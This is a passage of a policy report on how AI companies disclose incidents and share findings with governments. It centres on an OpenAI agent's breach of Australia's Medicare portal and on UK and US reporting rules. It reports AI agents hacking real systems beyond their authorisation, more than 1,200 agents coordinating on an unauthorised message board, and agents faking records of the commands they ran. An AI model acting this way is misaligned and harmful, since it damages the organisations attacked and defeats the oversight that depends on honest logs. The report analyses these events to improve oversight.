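| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, finds the email in a daily check | Its cybersecurity team |
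| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and reports it | The national cyber security centre |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Senior government |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI had the records but had not noticed what was in them. It then waited about 29 days before telling anyone, and the government took another nine to tell the Prime Minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the breach, and that Albanese said an investigation would examine why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason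 Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. If so, much of the delay came from caution and routine, and concealment isn't needed to explain it. But a company facing a possible criminal investigation has a reason to give innocent explanations. Outsiders would have to read the staff's messages to each other from August to check these.

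Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, though Altman may not have. The Australian government also wanted to control the news, and its staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

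OpenAI had no clear duty to report its agent's breach sooner. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. The Australian government has since promised to make reporting compulsory.

### Working from company summaries

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords. On 28 September the company published a longer account and an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online, OpenAI now said the model had retrieved credentials.

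OpenAI may simply have learned more in those 18 days. Kwon concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He is probably right, but a security team that trusted the first email might have seen no need to change its passwords. Someone who has only a company's summary cannot tell which statements are firm and which are the company's best guess so far.

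Secrecy can also prevent experts from sharing what they know. Suppose an employee of an AI company reviews a draft of an international report and sees that it understates what AI can do. She knows this from an unreleased model that she has promised not to discuss. She can object, but she cannot give her evidence, and the writers would be right to hesitate to change the text on her word alone. The published report might then be out of date even though a reviewer knew of the error.

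Shared data would settle some disagreements. In September Josh Hawley, an American senator, opened an investigation into the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said that OpenAI had detected the agents' rogue behaviour and called its decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. An independent review had not determined when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. The company's internal alerts and messages would probably show whether Hawley was right.

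Other disagreements, such as the one between specialists and superforecasters about the risk of human extinction, would probably remain even if outsiders had access to internal data. The data might at least narrow the part of that dispute that depends on how fast AI is improving.

### What outsiders do learn

Companies also disclose a good deal voluntarily. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Several companies have disclosed unfavorable results, saying that they could not rule out their models helping to make biological weapons.

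Australians know about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records. The company has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. It said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times reports that the review covers tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI also reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

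Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. Australia cannot repeat the search, so it has to take the company's word for this. Voluntary reports are also a poor way to compare companies, because the company that searches hardest may report the most incidents and look the most careless.

Outside evaluators can learn more than a company first announces. After the Hugging Face breach, two researchers from METR, which studies the abilities of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports their finding that more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board,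 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The review was narrow. METR mainly examined one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised boards since May. Hawley complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

Even OpenAI's records were not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in places made it look as if they had run different commands than they did. METR said the faking it found was small in scale, but a government could still be misled even if it received every log a company has.

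### How far ahead the hidden models are

Leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public, according to Bengio and colleagues. No public measurement seems to establish the size of this gap. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month lead would mean that internal models could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as public ones can, and a one-year lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

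Competition is a reason to expect a small gap between the models AI companies have internally and those they have released. A company that holds a model back for more testing earns nothing from customers on it and risks losing them to a less cautious rival. Stix and colleagues think competition could have the opposite effect once AI is good enough at research, because a model might then be worth more inside the company than on the market. The gap could therefore be small now and grow later without any announcement.

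The Medicare breach is weak evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. The model was still unreleased in October, nearly four months after the breach, but OpenAI had never planned to release it, so the delay does not show that it was four months ahead of public models. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". The missing safeguards may have mattered more than any extra ability. If so, a hidden model could be more dangerous than a public one without being more capable, and officials should ask companies about both the safeguards and the abilities of their unreleased models.

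A company could largely show officials how capable its best internal model is compared with its best public one by running the same tests on both and sharing both sets of results. It would have to repeat the tests regularly because, as Kwon and Casper note, companies can keep changing an internal system without releasing a new version, so outsiders may not know that the last comparison is out of date.

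## Ways to share sensitive findings with assessors and the public

A company that compares its internal model with its public one has to decide who sees the results. Publishing everything might help attackers, but telling a single official would leave everyone else unable to check the results or prepare. Tiered disclosure is a compromise in which a few vetted readers get the full information, a wider group gets less, and the public gets a summary.

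### From the laboratory to the public

In an invented example, a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can take over a type of controller that water companies use to run their pumps. The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, with no human help, at about £400 per attempt. The developer's safety staff know everything about the test. The table shows what other readers might be told.

| Reader | What they receive | What they do not receive | Who can challenge the omission |
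|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator | Access to the model without its safeguards, the test records and the attack itself | A copy of the model, and the training methods | The evaluator, who may have no legal power to insist |
| Cleared outside panel | The design and results of the tests, and the evaluator's doubts | The working attack, and unrelated commercial secrets | The panel, by appealing to an independent reviewer |
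| Affected operators | Which controllers are vulnerable, and how and when to protect them | How the model broke in | Operators, through their regulator |
| The public | What the model can do, how often it succeeds and how sure the evaluator is | The make of controller, until operators have had time to fix it | MPs, journalists and outside experts, by complaining to the reviewer |

The evaluator comes first because judging this kind of danger can require secret information that companies do not have. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), argued for this reason that only governments could run evaluations related to national security. The outside panel, which could resemble JASON, then checks the evaluator's reasoning.

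Some readers further down the table need details that readers above them do not. The controller's manufacturer may need the attack itself to write a fix, although the panel can do without it. A water company needs the controller's model number, which is of little use to an expert judging how dangerous the AI is. It therefore makes more sense to decide what to share with each reader by what they need the information for than by how much officials trust them.

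The findings should include the success rate at every stage of sharing. Reporting only that the model "usually fails" would be accurate, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, for about £4,000. Twenty attempts are also too few to measure the rate well, since the results are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Publishing these figures would help an attacker little, because the attacker would still need the method.

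In April 2026, AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute stressed it had tested the model under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and access. In the government's open letter to businesses that followed, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that new models could increasingly do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. A letter to every business in the country can get a board's attention, but engineers also need technical details, such as which controller to replace in a water system.

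### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

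The table compares these rules with less formal channels.

| Channel | Who receives the information | What they receive | Deadline | Legal force in December 2026 | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Serious incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury; about every three months for internal use | In force, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Safety plans and a report on each new model, with redactions; anonymised incident summaries from 2027 |
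| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | Serious incidents | 72 hours | Not yet in force | Safety plans and an annual report from the office |
| EU code of practice | The European AI Office | Safety plans, a report on each of the riskiest models, and serious incidents | Usually by release for a model; 2 to 15 days for an incident | Voluntary code under a binding law | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
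| UK and US government testing | The two countries' testing bodies | Access to models, often before release | Set by agreement | Voluntary agreements | Whatever results the testers publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists working inside a company | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Set by agreement | Company promises | Depends on the agreement |
| Whistleblowing in California | State or federal authorities, or the company itself | An employee's evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | None for the employee | In force | Usually nothing |

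The water-pump finding would not trigger any of the incident deadlines, because nothing has gone wrong yet. In California the developer would probably mention it in its next summary of risks from internal use, perhaps three months later, and in a public report if it released the model. The European duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they might not cover a model used only inside the company.

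Reporting laws can also fail to cover real incidents. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and it counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably met neither test. If it had met either one, a 15-day limit would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. A 72-hour limit would have required one by 15 August. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the breach. The report would also have gone to California officials, who had no duty to tell Australia.

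The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that disclosure can be quick. According to its *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI published an account and a technical report a week later, on 4 August. But AISI held all the records itself and chose to publish, and a company worried about lawsuits might choose differently.

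### Testing that depends on goodwill

AISI can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the institute had no statutory power, and that British regulators could not test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. AISI can still advise developers, though they can ignore its guidance. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

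The weakness became obvious in September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release. The reply was reassuring about Astra but did not address Anthropic's model. AISI said in a letter published that month that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1.

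Anthropic may not have been free to decide. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

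The American testing body has easier access to American companies than AISI does, but much less money. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and gives its budget as about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The two could share work, but a British official who relies on American results needs to know what the Americans have left out of them.

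Voluntary testing can also penalise the companies that cooperate. If one developer gives evaluators full access and another gives none, only the first will have its failures in a government report. An evaluator that expects to need a company's help again also has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for months and could follow an internal model as it changed, so they could see more than the METR and Redwood researchers who had six days to investigate the Hugging Face breach. In September Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, described OpenAI's later announcement as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which doesn't specify what they can see. In a November essay, Dario Amodei listed independent evaluators, testing and auditing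 among his principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

An evaluator who works beside a company's engineers every day may start to see problems as they do, and a company that can end the arrangement still has power over what the evaluator writes. The terms of the agreement therefore matter more than whether the evaluator works on site. A useful agreement would let evaluators query any internal model, read safety records without asking each time, and tell a regulator about a serious danger. It would also require the company to give public notice if it ended their access.

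### What MPs recommended

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted to replace much of this goodwill with law. In a letter of 4 September published by UK Parliament, the chair of another committee had already asked ministers which reporting rules covered incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether those rules were adequate. The business committee then invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that MPs planned to ask whether the companies would accept compulsory testing before release and compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour and loss of control.

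The committee published its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, on 18 November. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its findings. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. The committee identified ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including:

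- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses
- too few controls on internal deployment
- too little protection for whistleblowers

It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could demand independent checks of a safety claim, pause high-risk training or testing, and stop a company from releasing a model. Ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

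This division of labour would help with the problem of goodwill, because AISI's scientists could go on working closely with companies while somebody else demanded the documents. A cleared panel would also have a body to appeal to if a company withheld something.

A British law would be hard to apply to a model that an American company trains in America and never sells abroad. Parliament could make access a condition of doing business in Britain. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, suggested a similar condition for transparency. But a company might give up the British market instead, or the US government might forbid it to comply. The committee's proposals would therefore work best alongside the international agreement it also recommended.

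Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a formal response was not due until January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, explained some of the government's thinking on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept. Under them, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage risks. This is close to what the select committee wanted, but Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, while the select committee wanted a regulator that could compel them.

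The government has made more progress on a different reporting duty. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A water company would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its pumps, but the bill, as the government described it, would not require a developer to report that its model was capable of this.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

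Burnham's speech drew on a four-page letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute released the letter at his request on the afternoon of 30 November. The institute's two directors signed it, and their names are listed on its page for the document, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The main subject was the use of AI to build better AI. The directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, quotes their conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The directors also wrote that current safety techniques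 have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The directors introduced the conclusion with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". This was honest but hard to use, because "could" is compatible with a 5% chance or a 90% chance. A rough range, with a date and a definition of "faster than the ability to oversee", would have given ministers more information and let outsiders check later whether they had been right.

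The claim about safety techniques is easier to dispute. A company with good evidence that its techniques will work on more capable systems can publish it. If no company does, the claim looks stronger, though an outsider cannot rule out secret evidence.

Inc. Russia reports that the institute drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was managing almost six eight-hour days' worth of AI agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

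The public could check little of this. Anthropic had published the 26% figure in September and acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so outsiders could criticise the method but not repeat the count. OpenAI's figure implies a twelvefold increase in the work agents do, but not in useful results, since a researcher may discard most of what the agents produce. According to Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledged that much of their data came from developers' internal assessments. They also gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data.

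AISI's tests provide more independent evidence. ITPro reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures show that AI is getting better at hacking, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can run a research programme, where people still choose the questions and interpret unclear results.

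On the same day, the AI Security Institute published *Technical primer*, an introduction to the subject for general readers. It explains how AI could speed up AI research, what developers could do, and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It also notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Someone who read both documents would understand the uncertainty better than someone who read only the press coverage.

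Burnham read the directors' conclusion to MPs with its caveat included, but he also said the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The Downing Street press release repeated the claim about a tipping point but left out the words "highly uncertain". Officials often drop caveats like this when they shorten a finding for a wider audience. Anyone could notice the omission in this case because the letter was public.

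AISI's letter was published within a day of its date, which is much better than the exercise reports on coronavirus and influenza, which the public could not read for years. But publication was the Prime Minister's choice. A letter released that quickly was probably written with the public in mind, so it may not include what AISI tells ministers in private. If AISI had concluded that the government's own plans were failing, Burnham would have had less reason to ask for the letter's release.

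### When experts may speak

Tiered disclosure can fail if the people with the most access have promised to say nothing. Former employees of AI companies told the Commons business committee that contractual restrictions and the risk of losing money can discourage staff from raising concerns. Someone who could lose £2 million in shares for criticising a former employer has a strong reason to stay quiet, even if a court would probably not enforce the agreement.

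SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across the water-pump test might have to rely on weaker general laws. In the EU, wider whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a model can have a dangerous ability without anyone having breached the Act.

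British law already cancels any part of a contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. But it protects workers most readily when they go to their employer or a designated regulator, and Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. The one MPs proposed could be designated to receive these disclosures.

Outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements need similar protection. An agreement could forbid them to publish details of the attack on the water pumps but let them report a serious danger to a named authority and say publicly that they disagree with the official summary. The employee who knows from an unreleased model that a passage in a draft international report is out of date could then show her evidence to a cleared panel. The panel could tell the report's writers that the passage was wrong without revealing how it knew.

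### Redactions, leaks and vague summaries

Officials have reasons to remove too much from published findings. They may lose their jobs for releasing a dangerous detail, but they probably won't be criticized for withholding a harmless one. The developer may also ask them to remove facts that are only embarrassing, such as how long it knew about the problem. A presumption of publication, like the one the House of Lords proposed for the national risk assessment, would make officials justify each removal.

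SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as the same concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing. A better rule would require a separate reason for each redaction, because a developer could use a single general reason, such as "security", to justify removing anything in the document.

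Time limits on secrecy suit some findings better than others. Security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days to fix a weakness before they publish it. The make of a vulnerable water controller could therefore become public after 90 days unless the evaluator showed that many operators still had not installed the fix. Instructions for making a pathogen more contagious would remain dangerous for decades, so officials should review them regularly without promising to release them.

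The risk of leaks grows with each reader. If each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. Officials therefore have good reason to show the working attack to very few people, but they can still warn water companies, since a leaked warning does much less damage than a leaked attack. They can also cut the risk by letting panel members read the material in a secure room instead of sending them copies.

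A public summary can be so vague that nobody can dispute it. For example, the statement "The model showed increased cyber capability in some tests" would be true of almost any new model. The evaluator could avoid this by always publishing basic facts: the date of the test, whether the safeguards were on, the number of attempts and successes, whether the company already uses the model internally, and whether any panel member disagreed.

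The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives figures such as the success rate of models on hour-long software tasks, which rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute also found substantial differences in the level of protection between developers. A hospital choosing an AI supplier would need to know whose safeguards are weak, but the institute might lose access to a company's models if it named that company.

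Someone who has seen the full version has to check any shorter versions. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who can read secret material and whose reports ministers must lay before Parliament. A similar reviewer for AI could compare what the evaluator, the panel, the operators and the public each received. She could hear complaints about redactions, order the release of harmless details, and say publicly when a summary was misleading. She would need her own technical staff, and a fixed term so that ministers could not remove her for using these powers.

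Even this reviewer could check only what the developer had recorded and handed over. If OpenAI's staff had asked her in July to review their disclosures, she would have found nothing about Medicare, because they had not yet noticed the breach. She would need the power to order a company to search its old test records, and a way to tell whether it had done so properly.
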